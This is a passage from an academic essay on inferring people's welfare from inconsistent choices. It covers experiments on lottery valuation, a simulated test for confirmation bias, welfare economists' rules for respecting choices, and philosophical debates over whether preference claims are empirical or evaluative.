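The psychologist Uri Simonsohn, with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75 percent of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. Incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance, came from 21 percent of participants, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

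Confused answers can create the pattern on their own. Suppose two thirds of participants value everything correctly, and the others pick a number between $0 and $25 at random. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's average is $5.83 for 10 percent of $25 and $19.17 for 90 percent. The group seems to overvalue small probabilities and undervalue large ones, although nobody in it has that tendency. Confusion could also explain the correlation between mirrors and lotteries, because someone who answers one set of questions carelessly will probably do the same with the other.

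Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the critics got a different result mainly because they used medians instead of means. Even among people who answered every comprehension question correctly, the mean valuations of mirrors were wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts. Both findings can be true, because if 55 out of 100 people give the correct value, 35 go too high and 10 go too low, the median is correct but the mean is probably too high. Oprea adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people how the payments worked, and that participants made fewer errors as they went through them.

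He adds that about three quarters of the wrong answers, for mirrors and lotteries alike, err in the direction prospect theory predicts. But random answers would mostly err that way too. The correct value for 10 percent of $25 is $2.50, and 90 percent of the range from $0 to $25 lies above it. For 25 percent, it is $6.25, with 75 percent of the range above it. So this figure doesn't show whether people share a shortcut or weren't paying attention.

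A better test is to offer a plain choice, such as $2.50 for sure or a 10 percent chance of $25. Random answers would then push the results towards an even split instead of towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. Wu ran an experiment of this kind, and according to Data Colada, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they chose lotteries, but not when they chose mirrors. However, Oprea cites an earlier experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly the same choices with mirrors as with lotteries. The two results conflict, but the disagreement is about how people behave, so further experiments of this kind could settle it.

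Even if Oprea is right about the mirrors, a participant's error with a mirror doesn't show that she has made the same error with a lottery. Suppose she values both at $19, and the experimenter explains how to work out the average. She will surely raise her price for the mirror to $22.50. She may raise her price for the lottery too, which would suggest that $19 was a miscalculation. Or she may keep it at $19 because she dislikes having one chance in ten of getting nothing. It would be worth asking her which she would do, as Nielsen and Rehbeck asked their participants.

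Her answer would show whether the original price failed to serve her own aims, but not how much risk she ought to accept, because the lottery has no correct price equivalent to the mirror's $22.50.

### Biased users who look unbiased

Researchers can also change the outcome of a choice after someone has made it. For example, Biechy and colleagues use forced failures to detect confirmation bias.

Their simulated user chooses repeatedly among several options. Each option has a fixed success rate, which she doesn't know and has to learn from experience. In each round, she draws a plausible success rate for every option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. A biased user does the same, but she misperceives some outcomes. She registers a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If the true success rate is s, the rate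 she experiences is therefore:

u × s + v × (1 − s)

Here are the results for two options and two kinds of bias:

| True success rate | Experienced rate if u = 0.8 and v = 0.2 | Experienced rate if u = 0.3 and v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Nobody can distinguish the user in the middle column from an unbiased user whose options really do succeed 62 and 38 percent of the time by looking only at their choices. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they have the same probability of picking each option in the first round. Whichever option they pick, they also have the same probability of registering a success. Their beliefs therefore change in the same way, and their choice probabilities match again in the second round and every later one.

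This may not matter much in practice, because both users end up preferring the better option. The last column is more worrying, because the biased user comes to prefer the option that succeeds only 30 percent of the time, and her choices look exactly like those of an unbiased user who has found the better option. An assistant that learned from her choices would keep recommending the worse option.

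This resembles the sign flip in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, but here the ambiguity is easier to resolve. Biechy and colleagues assume that the observer sees only the user's choices. If he could also see how often each option succeeded, he could compare those rates with her choices and find out whether she was biased. The claim that she is biased is therefore an ordinary empirical hypothesis, provided everyone agrees on what counts as a success.

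### Making a favourite option fail

Confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence, can keep her choosing a poor option. In one simulation, users with this bias chose among four options, the best of which succeeded 80 percent of the time. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, they got stuck on an option that succeeded only half the time. Over 1,000 rounds, their average regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best option) was 17 times that of unbiased users.

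Such a user would mislead Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method for people whose average regret shrinks over time, because hers doesn't.

Suppose a user is as confident in her favourite option as someone who has counted five successes in six tries, and she expects the alternatives to succeed less than 40 percent of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has counted 5 successes in 22 tries, or 23 percent, and will probably switch. A user who explains away every forced failure and counts it as a success has 21 successes in 22 tries, or 95 percent, and will almost certainly stay. In the simulations, 16 failures were enough to tell the two apart with few errors.

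To prove that the test works, Biechy and colleagues show that explaining away one failure makes the biased user less likely to notice the next. If she starts out confident enough, she has only a small chance of ever noticing a failure, even in an endless series of them. The unbiased user counts every failure, so her estimate falls towards zero.

The bias in this simulation was extreme. At that level of confidence, the biased user would notice only about one failure in 3,600. Weaker biases are harder to detect, and even 600 rounds weren't enough to detect some of them. It is also unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening, because the proof about indistinguishable users covers only fixed distortions.

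The test could refute either of the two hypotheses it compares. If the user gives up on the option, she doesn't have the strong confirmation bias the researchers modeled. If she stays, she isn't the unbiased user they modeled. But they chose both models in advance, and she may fit neither. For example, she may be unbiased but have used the option much more than they assumed, with 500 successes in 600 tries. After 16 more failures she still expects it to succeed 81 percent of the time, so she stays, and the test wrongly classifies her as biased.

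She might also stay out of habit, or because she correctly suspects that somebody is rigging the results. The researchers could test these explanations separately, for instance by asking her how many failures she remembers. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, changing goals and attitudes to risk could all affect a real person's choices. They haven't tried the method on people, and they say sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive outside a simulation. They also think researchers should never fabricate outcomes, and should use only low-stakes settings with participants' consent.

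The model treats the true outcome as what matters and the user's perception of it as a distortion. That is reasonable for a drug meant to lower blood pressure. If a patient is convinced that it works and feels better while her blood pressure stays high, the drug has failed, and a monitor can show this. But if the drug is a painkiller and she hurts less because she is convinced that it works, she has got what she took it for. A researcher using the model could still record a failure that she has explained away.

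## How welfare economists choose which choices to respect

For most of the twentieth century, economists who judged policies by what people want assumed that people choose consistently. They took whatever someone chose to be better for her than what she turned down, so they couldn't count any choice as a mistake. Then experiments showed that many people choose differently depending on how the same options are described or arranged. If a customer takes the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is there, the old rule implies that each is better for her than the other.

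Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that when people choose inconsistently, economists rely on value judgments, often unstated, to decide which choices to respect. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev write the main judgments as formulas, which makes conflicts between them easier to find.

### What moves a choice and what matters to it

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev start by listing the properties of each option. In their example, a man is deciding whether to vote for a politician called Smith:

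| Property of Smith | Influences the vote | The voter knows about it | Relevant to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political agenda | yes | yes | yes |
| Visibility on social media | yes | no | no |
| Has a team that artificially boosts this visibility | no | no | yes |
| Boldness | no | yes | no |

They call a property motivational if it influences the choice, and relevant if it helps determine which option is better for the chooser. A property that is motivational but not relevant belongs to the context. In this example, the only such property is Smith's visibility, but in other cases it could be the order of the options, the weather or the time of day.

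Researchers can use evidence to fill in the columns on influence and knowledge. They could show some voters more posts about Smith than they show others and compare their votes, and ask voters what they know about him. The last column contains the economist's own judgment. She thinks the boosting matters because it makes Smith untrustworthy, but the voter might hear about it and consider it normal campaigning.

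### Three values that link choices to welfare

Let x C<sub>γ</sub> y mean that someone chooses x over y in context γ, and let x ≻<sub>γ</sub> y mean that x is better for her than y in that context. An economist can observe C but not ≻, so she needs a rule to get from one to the other. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe three:

| Value | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | x ≻<sub>γ</sub> y only if x C<sub>γ′</sub> y for some γ′, and x ≻<sub>γ</sub> y if x C<sub>γ′</sub> y for every γ′ | x can't be better than y for someone who never chooses it over y, and must be better for someone who always does |
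| Normative context-independence | ≻<sub>γ</sub> = ≻<sub>γ′</sub> for all γ and γ′ | What is better for her is the same in every context |
| Consumer sovereignty | C<sub>γ</sub> = ≻<sub>γ</sub> for every γ | Whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context |

Suppose someone chooses x over y in every context. Normative individualism then implies that x is better for her in every context. Her welfare ranking is therefore the same in every context, as context-independence requires, and always matches her choices, as consumer sovereignty requires. Economists who assumed that choices never vary with context could accept all three values without noticing that they were different.

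If she instead chooses x in one context and y in another, consumer sovereignty implies that x is better for her in the first and y in the second. Context-independence rules this out, so an economist has to give up one of the two principles. If the economist keeps consumer sovereignty, anything that influences a choice counts as relevant, which amounts to changing the last column of the table about Smith.

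### The disease problem

An experiment shows how much can depend on which choices economists respect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72 percent chose the programme that would save 200 for certain.

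Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of these students chose the sure programme.

Each person saw only one wording, so the experiment doesn't show anyone contradicting herself. But if the two groups were alike, we can estimate the minimum share of people who would have done so if shown both. At most 22 percent would take the sure programme under both wordings, and 72 percent take it when they read about lives saved, so at least 50 percent would switch to the gamble when they read about deaths. With groups of this size, that 50 could easily be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. We can't tell from the data which students would switch.

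Suppose Nadia, a hypothetical health official, reads both versions a week apart and switches in this way. There are four possible views about which programme is better by her lights under each wording:

| Lives saved | Deaths | Individualism | Context-independence | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Sure | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
| Gamble | Gamble | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
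| Sure | Gamble | allowed | ruled out | allowed |
| Gamble | Sure | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |

Normative individualism allows every row, even the last, in which Nadia gets it wrong both times. Context-independence implies that exactly one of her choices was wrong, without implying which. Consumer sovereignty implies that both were right, so a government that wanted to follow her preferences would have to decide how to word the question first. (It is a little odd to speak of Nadia's welfare here, since the people at risk are 600 strangers, but the same conflict would arise if she were choosing an operation for herself.)

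A researcher could still ask Nadia whether she read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean she thought the two versions described different programmes. The students had been told that the estimates were exact, but some may have missed this. If Nadia understood both versions, though, it is hard to think of an observation that would show how much risk she ought to take with other people's lives.

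Other inconsistencies are easier to resolve. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. In one, they could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the other, they could take a sure loss of $750 or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair of answers, from 73 percent, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. Only 3 percent chose it, but when 86 other people saw each pair already combined, all of them chose it. We can call the popular pair a mistake by people's own aims if we assume only that they prefer more money to less. The disease problem needs a stronger assumption, because each programme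 turns out better than the other in some cases.

### Which choices count as errors

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev compare economists' methods by their theories of error, meaning accounts of when a choice fails to serve the chooser's welfare. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel have one of the narrowest. They count x as better than y for someone if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses each over the other, they leave the two unranked.

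Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves some comparisons open, as an experiment with coffee mugs shows. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found that students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given one wanted $7.12 to sell it. Suppose one person had both valuations. Under the rule, the mug is better for her than $2 and worse than $8. It is neither better nor worse than $5, because she would take the $5 if she didn't have the mug and keep the mug if she did.

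The rule can never rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. If she were offered all three, she couldn't choose b because a is available, c because b is, or a because c is. But she has to choose something, even if one of the options is to take nothing. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can settle more comparisons without overruling some of her choices.

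Welfare economists also have to decide which features of a situation to ignore. Some suggest testing whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if an official picks it for her, so they count colour as part of what she gets. If she chooses at midnight, the time belongs only to her act of choosing, so they treat it as a condition that may affect her decision but not the value of the options. They accept that other economists might classify features differently.

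Suppose that at noon Ruth prefers an early night, but at 11:45 that night she prefers a fourth episode. By this rule, neither is better for her. Some people would trust her noon choice because temptation is far away, and others would trust her later choice because that is when she can appreciate the episode. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." We could ask Ruth which choice should count, but her answer could also depend on when we ask, and we would need a further choice to decide whether to trust it.

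Bernheim and Rangel exclude choices based on a misunderstanding of the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard this choice because the pedestrian didn't notice the traffic, and they would use eye tests, brain scans or questions about what people know to identify similar cases. Whether the pedestrian noticed the car is a question for psychology. Counting informed choices but not ones made in ignorance is a judgment about welfare, though hardly anyone would reject it in this case. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find the method less helpful for someone who knows what alcohol does to her health and drinks anyway.

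The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have a much broader theory of error, which covers any decision that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein advise her to pick the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". But Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, quote an earlier article in which Sunstein and Thaler say that such customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". If so, it is hard to see how the director could use the customers' own judgment to choose an arrangement.

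Parts of this theory are testable. An experimenter can give customers more information and see whether they choose differently, but she can't give them unlimited cognitive abilities. And before we can say that Ruth would go to bed if she had complete self-control, we must decide that her wish to watch is the one that needs controlling.

The economist Robert Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, does not use a theory of error. Thoma (2020) explains Sugden's opportunity criterion in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Under this criterion, people are better off whenever they keep all their options and gain a new one, so adding an off switch for autoplay would make Ruth better off. If both settings are already available, the criterion gives no reason to prefer either as the default. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that it also does not account for addiction,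 or for supermarkets that use scent to change what shoppers want.

Daniel Kahneman once proposed measuring welfare by adding up how good or bad each moment feels, ignoring choices. Suppose Ruth watches a fourth episode instead of sleeping. She rates that hour at 4, where sleep would have been 0, but tiredness makes each of the next ten hours half a point worse. The total is 4 − 5 = −1, so watching was a mistake by this standard. But a month later, she may remember the episode fondly and have forgotten the tiredness. Psychologists could measure both the moments and the memory, but they would still have to decide which matters more. Kahneman originally favoured the moments and later thought that memory might matter more. Bernheim thinks measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties, and prefers to define welfare by choice.

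Glenn Harrison and Don Ross base their welfare judgments only on choices made under controlled conditions. They estimate people's attitudes to risk from simple lotteries in a laboratory, then use the estimates to judge the same people's insurance purchases. This method relies on the psychological assumption that irrelevant features influence people less in the laboratory. Oprea's experiments give reason to doubt that assumption, because people in them misvalued boxes of money that involved no risk.

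Here is how Lecouteux and Mitrouchev classify these methods, with what each would imply about Nadia:

| Method | Value it keeps | Nadia's two choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Both, but only for options she ranks the same way in every context | The programmes stay unranked |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Context-independence | One was wrong |
| Harrison and Ross | Context-independence | One was wrong, judged by how she chooses in a laboratory |
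| Sugden | Consumer sovereignty | Both stand |
| Adding up moments | Neither | Neither choice is decisive |

### The dispute over the inner rational agent

Thaler and Sunstein's method is a form of preference purification, which means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on without reasoning errors. Infante and colleagues argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They object that economists proceed as if this agent existed, by assuming that a person's choices would be consistent without the errors, though they don't accuse anyone of literally believing in it.

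One of their examples is a study by Read and van Leeuwen, who offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, even when the delivery time was the same. Hungry people probably pay more attention to how filling a snack will be. But attention also explains why people who have just had lunch pick apples. A psychologist can explain both choices without saying which pattern of attention is correct, so calling one an error adds nothing to the explanation.

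This part of the argument is about psychology, and a better theory of attention could overturn it. Infante and colleagues also complain that economists never say what correct reasoning is. They argue that, on a plausible account, someone could reason perfectly and still find no reason to prefer either the apple or the Mars bar, so it would not be an error for her to choose based on how hungry she is. That is a claim about what rationality requires, so measuring attention won't settle it.

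Welfare economists accept that some choices can be corrected. For example, energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can call this a mistake by the customers' own aims because the tariffs can be ranked by final price, whatever customers think of them. An apple and a Mars bar have no comparable ranking, so we can't identify a mistake between them in the same way.

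The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that "preference purification", a term they took from him, doesn't require an inner agent. Joe, for example, cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to infer that Joe would prefer fruit to cake if he were free of certain flaws. Hausman considers such a preference useful evidence of what is good for Joe, but doesn't think Joe's welfare consists in satisfying it.

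Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), adds some details about Joe. He also values small pleasures, and he thinks that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. To say that he truly prefers fruit, we have to trust his judgment at the mirror over his judgment in the cafeteria. We could ask him which judgment reflects his true self, but his answer may depend on whether he is at the mirror or in the cafeteria when we ask.

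Hausman also suggested finding out what people prefer by offering them the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that psychologists have tried this for decades. People may pick one option when choosing directly between two but put a higher price on the other, and neither method is obviously biased.

Hausman's argument works better if Joe always regrets choosing cake and never regrets choosing fruit. A diary could show whether he does. If so, the mirror has no rival, although we still have to assume that regret is a guide to what is good for him. If he sometimes regrets cake and sometimes regrets fruit, deciding which regrets to follow is a judgment about his welfare.

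### Purification without an inner agent

Lukas Beck, another philosopher, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which depends on how a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how she arrived at them. In his view, someone's purified preferences are those she would have if we made her attitudes coherent while changing them as little as possible. We can describe this version of her without finding anything like it in her brain, so Beck avoids the psychological objection.

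However, more than one change may count as the smallest. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to eat cake. He would become coherent if he switched to fruit or if he stopped caring about his health. Beck would favour the switch to fruit, on the commonplace grounds that health is usually good for people. This seems reasonable, but it is a claim about welfare that doesn't follow from coherence. Nadia's case is harder. She would be coherent if she always took the sure programme or always took the gamble, and we have no similar commonplace about which is better.

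Thoma raises another problem with relying on preferences that a person would have only under better conditions. Someone who already knew everything would have no wish to read or learn, but this doesn't show that reading is bad for a person who doesn't. Beck replies that the preferences of a more coherent version of a person can be evidence of what is good for the actual person, provided that the two differ only in coherence. This principle is also a claim about welfare. It is plausible for someone who merely hasn't noticed that two of her plans clash, but less so for someone whose plans clash because she wants two things she can't have together.

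Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, cites Beck in arguing that purification needs no inner agent. He also makes a stronger claim, that people are well off to the extent that their informed preferences are satisfied, meaning the preferences they can form from accurate information and careful judgment. He doesn't require complete information or perfect consistency. Someone who makes a few circular choices usually makes many that fit together, and he thinks economists can reconstruct her preferences from those. If her price for something changes with the wording, they can at least set upper and lower limits on it, as with the mug.

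He gives weight to consistency partly because inconsistent people can be exploited. For example, someone could describe the two programmes in terms of lives saved and charge Nadia a dollar to swap the gamble for the sure one, then describe them in terms of deaths and charge her another dollar to swap back. She would end up where she began, two dollars poorer. Whether she would pay is an empirical question. If she would, she has a good reason to settle on one programme, but settling on either one would protect her equally well.

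Fumagalli concedes that reconstructing informed preferences typically depends on value judgments about welfare. He doesn't count this against his theory, because the concept of welfare is partly evaluative and other theories face the same difficulty. That defence is fair, but an economist who uses the theory to purify someone's preferences is still typically making value judgments as well as reporting facts about that person's psychology.

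### When neither choice is a mistake

Thoma agrees with Infante and colleagues that people have no complete set of consistent preferences behind their choices. If they did, every inconsistency would be weakness of will, meaning that people were acting against their better judgment. This poorly describes people who choose Allais's pattern, because many of them stand by it after hearing the argument against it.

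She suggests that people instead have desires about particular features of their options, such as taste, health and cost, and weigh them only when they have to choose. Nadia may want to be certain of saving some people and also want everyone to have a chance. If she has no settled view of how much each desire matters, both of her choices may be permissible ways of weighing them. An economist should then accept that neither programme is determinately better by Nadia's own standards.

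This gives Bernheim and Rangel's method a justification that doesn't depend on an inner agent. If someone always chooses x over y, her desires presumably favour x however she weighs them. If she switches between the two, her desires may be too imprecise to rank them. Thoma makes an exception for mistakes, using two tests from Bernheim's later work. The person must have misread her options in a way that conflicts with the information she had, and the misreading must have changed her choice.

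Psychologists can investigate whether people form preferences on the spot. Thoma makes a further claim, that satisfying people's basic desires is what makes them better off. She makes it because she wants economists to defer to people's own views of their interests, though she admits that correcting how people pursue their aims is still mildly paternalistic.

Her view also gives less guidance than the people who set policies might like. If it is indeterminate whether Ruth is better off with sleep or with the fourth episode, the designers of her assistant wouldn't wrong her by choosing either autoplay setting, but they still have to choose one.

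### Consumer autonomy

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want to keep normative individualism without treating every choice as correct. They propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty called consumer autonomy, under which a person's choice shows what is better for her (C<sub>γ</sub> = ≻<sub>γ</sub>) only if she knows about every property of the context that influences it. The voter doesn't know that Smith's visibility affects his choice, so his vote may not show which candidate is better for him.

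An economist who accepts this would try to tell people what is influencing them, instead of calculating what they would have chosen without that influence. For example, the economist would show Nadia both wordings side by side. She might then settle on one programme, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices when they saw those choices next to a rule they had endorsed. In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2024) apply this idea to comparing situations, and count one as better than another if people in it are aware of more of the contexts in which they could face the choice.

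They acknowledge that knowledge isn't enough, because a smoker may know exactly what triggers her craving and wish that it didn't. They therefore add that a person must accept the influence, but they have no formula for this condition. A formula would require a model of how someone bargains with herself.

Ruth's case shows why that gap is serious. She knows that autoplay keeps her up, but whether she accepts its influence depends on when we ask her, as with Joe and his cake.

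The proposal does at least suggest that her assistant could remind her at 11:45 p.m. of her bedtime and at noon of how much she enjoyed the previous night's episodes. Researchers could test whether the noon reminder changes when she goes to bed. But the assistant could also make her aware of still more contexts by telling her about the effects of the lighting, the weather and the order of the menu. Someone has to decide which of these deserve her attention.

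## What kind of claim "that choice was a mistake" is

Suppose a friend tells Ruth that watching a fourth episode on Tuesday was a mistake, and Ruth says it wasn't. They agree about when she went to bed, how tired she was the next day and what she had planned at noon. Their disagreement may be about a further fact, such as what she really wants, or about the standard for judging her choice. Philosophers have defended both views and several others. Which view is right matters to anyone who builds an error into a planner, because it determines what kind of reason could show that the planner is wrong.

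### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. In their comparison, a person's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". To infer the reward function from the behaviour, an observer has to add an assumption about her planner.

They also put the point in terms of probability. Take only the impulse and inertia planners, and suppose Ruth wants either sleep or episodes. The impulse planner produces her policy only if she wants sleep, and the inertia planner only if she wants episodes. Suppose an observer starts out 80 percent sure that Ruth has the impulse planner and considers the two wants equally likely. After learning her whole policy, he will be 80 percent sure that she wants sleep. His final confidence that she wants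 sleep always equals his initial confidence in the impulse planner, so if he had started at 20 percent, he would have ended at 20 percent.

The comparison with Hume is loose, though. "Ruth wants sleep" describes Ruth, so it is an "is" claim even if nobody can infer it from her behaviour, whereas "Ruth ought to go to bed" is an "ought" claim.

A more serious objection is that every inference beyond the data needs an added assumption. Hume made this point too. Bread has always nourished people, but to conclude that it will nourish them tomorrow, we have to assume that nature will carry on as before. A baker who assumes this isn't making a value judgment. Alexandrova quotes Elizabeth Anderson's version of the point, which is that evidence never logically entails a scientific theory, just as facts never logically entail a value judgment. So the need for an extra assumption doesn't show that the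 assumption is about values.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions "normative" because they encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The first kind of belief, such as that most people want a good night's sleep, is a guess about people, while the second kind, such as that a rational person sticks to her noon plan, is a standard for judging them.

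### Same predictions, different advice

One way to tell an empirical hypothesis from a value judgment is to change an assumption and see what else changes. If the change affects what someone should do for the person but doesn't affect any prediction, the assumption looks like a value judgment.

| Change of assumption | Predictions | What someone should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bread will nourish people tomorrow → it will poison them | change | changes |
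| General relativity → a rival theory that predicts the same observations | stay the same | stays the same |
| Impulse model of Ruth → inertia model | stay the same | changes |

This test answers part of the objection about induction. We will get more evidence about bread at breakfast tomorrow, but Ruth's assistant could watch her every evening without getting evidence for one of these models over the other, and it still has to act on one of them.

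However, the test's result depends on what the observer can see. The poker player Alice would make the same call whether she wanted to win money or to flatter Bob. If the observer sees only her call, the test would classify a question about her thinking as a value judgment. If the observer can also read her algorithm, the two hypotheses make different predictions and the question becomes empirical. To be useful, the test has to cover every possible observation, including observations of the brain.

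Even then, it can mistake a hidden fact for a value judgment. Suppose a surgeon uses a drug that paralyses patients and erases their memory of the operation. The drug may also stop the pain, or patients may feel everything and forget it. If no scan could ever distinguish these possibilities, we would predict the same observations either way, but the surgeon would still have a strong reason to care which was true. Whether the patient is in pain isn't up to the surgeon, though. What Ruth wants could be a hidden fact of the same kind.

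The test can also miss value judgments. One friend may think early nights are good for Ruth because she feels better after them, and another because health is good for people whether or not they notice it. Replacing one belief with the other changes no prediction, and both friends would send her to bed tonight. They would disagree only in an unusual case, such as if Ruth were offered a pill that made her feel rested without improving her health.

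A claim about what someone should do also relies on an unstated premise. A doctor who learns that a patient is allergic to penicillin should change the prescription because doctors shouldn't harm their patients, but the allergy itself isn't a value judgment. Similarly, the choice between the impulse and inertia models affects what the assistant should do only if the assistant should give Ruth what she wants. The test does show that the evidence can run out before the designers have reached a decision, but it can't show whether there is still a fact about what Ruth wants at that point.

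### Wants as the best interpretation of a person

Interpretivists, the best-known of whom are Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, say that facts about what people want are facts about how best to make sense of those people. On their view, nobody could first find out what Ruth wants and then check whether she pursues it sensibly, because part of wanting something is behaving in ways that make sense for someone who wants it.

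In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what every particle in him is doing and what he would have done in other circumstances. This person knows far more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. He proposes six principles, two of which matter here.

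The Rationalization Principle requires an interpreter to find beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, raising it should be a good idea given what he believes and wants. The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing and desiring what the interpreter thinks he ought to. Lewis adjusts this for Karl's history, since Karl may have seen misleading evidence and may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

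In Lewis's view, these principles have both definitional and empirical content. By definition, nothing counts as someone's beliefs and desires unless it more or less conforms to these principles. The empirical claim is that nearly every human being has such beliefs and desires.

This is a good explanation of why nobody takes the anti-greedy decomposition seriously. No psychologist has run an experiment to show that Ruth doesn't hate everything she does, and none is needed if a state that always made her avoid something wouldn't count as wanting it. The same reasoning supports a positive β. Researchers who exclude negative values are using "reward" to mean something that people tend to pursue. They haven't discovered that people pursue their aims better than chance, and they aren't imposing their own tastes.

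We can use a standard of rationality to interpret someone without praising or blaming her. *The Normativity of Intentionality* discusses a suggestion, rejected by Davidson, that calling an event an action also means judging it good or bad. A historian can work out what a general wanted by assuming that he chose sensible means, without approving of his war.

Davidson thought this reliance on rationality set psychology apart from physics. His former collaborator Patrick Suppes replied, in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, that Davidson had separated the two too sharply. Suppes quoted the historian Clifford Truesdell, who wrote that experiments had never greatly influenced people who study rational mechanics, the mathematical theory of motion. If that is right, physicists also rely on principles that didn't come from experiments, so relying on such principles doesn't make a science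 evaluative.

The main difficulty for interpretivism is that an interpreter can't locate people's errors just by assuming that people are largely rational. On each of the impulse and inertia models, Ruth chooses well in one situation and badly in the other. The Rationalization Principle by itself favours the greedy decomposition, in which she never chooses badly. An interpreter can use Charity to rule that out, but only by relying on their own values. Lewis admits this, and asks whether it would be better to go by an opinion we don't hold.

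Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same person differently. Someone who gets up at five every morning might choose the impulse model of Ruth, while someone who loves late-night television might choose the inertia model. In that case, the modeller's preferences do affect the result.

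They also argue that the Rationalization Principle can't do what Lewis and Davidson wanted. Both relied on a decision theory by Richard Jeffrey, in which people rank statements by how much they would like them to be true. Such a ranking determines only the product of how probable a person considers something and how desirable she finds it. Here are two interpretations of Ruth as she waits for the last episode of a series:

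| The last episode is | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| good | 30% likely, desirability 10 | 48% likely, desirability 6.25 |
| ordinary | 40% likely, desirability 0 | 40% likely, desirability 0 |
| awful | 30% likely, desirability −10 | 12% likely, desirability −25 |

The products are 3, 0 and −3 in both columns. Ruth's ranking of every combination, such as "good or ordinary", is also the same under both interpretations. But she thinks a good ending is less likely than an ordinary one in the first interpretation and more likely in the second. If 30 percent of such endings are good and 30 percent are awful, her beliefs are accurate on the first interpretation, while on the second she is too optimistic and very upset by awful endings. So we can't tell from her preferences whether she has a bias.

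Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that other decision theories don't solve the problem. Some leave a person's beliefs undetermined in the same way. Others only work if people's preferences meet conditions that real people can't satisfy, or if the interpreter has information about a person's mind that the physical facts don't provide. This argument assumes that Ruth has definite beliefs. An interpretivist could reply that if the two interpretations fit equally well, there is no fact about which is correct.

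Lewis was reluctant to say that. He held it as an article of faith that if two very different interpretations perfectly satisfied all the known principles, we must have missed a principle. But he accepted that there may be no single answer when no interpretation fits perfectly, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. Ruth may be a milder case. If so, her assistant's designers won't learn from more neuroscience whether she wants sleep more than episodes, and they will have to decide how to treat someone whose desires conflict.

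### Can experiments show that people are irrational?

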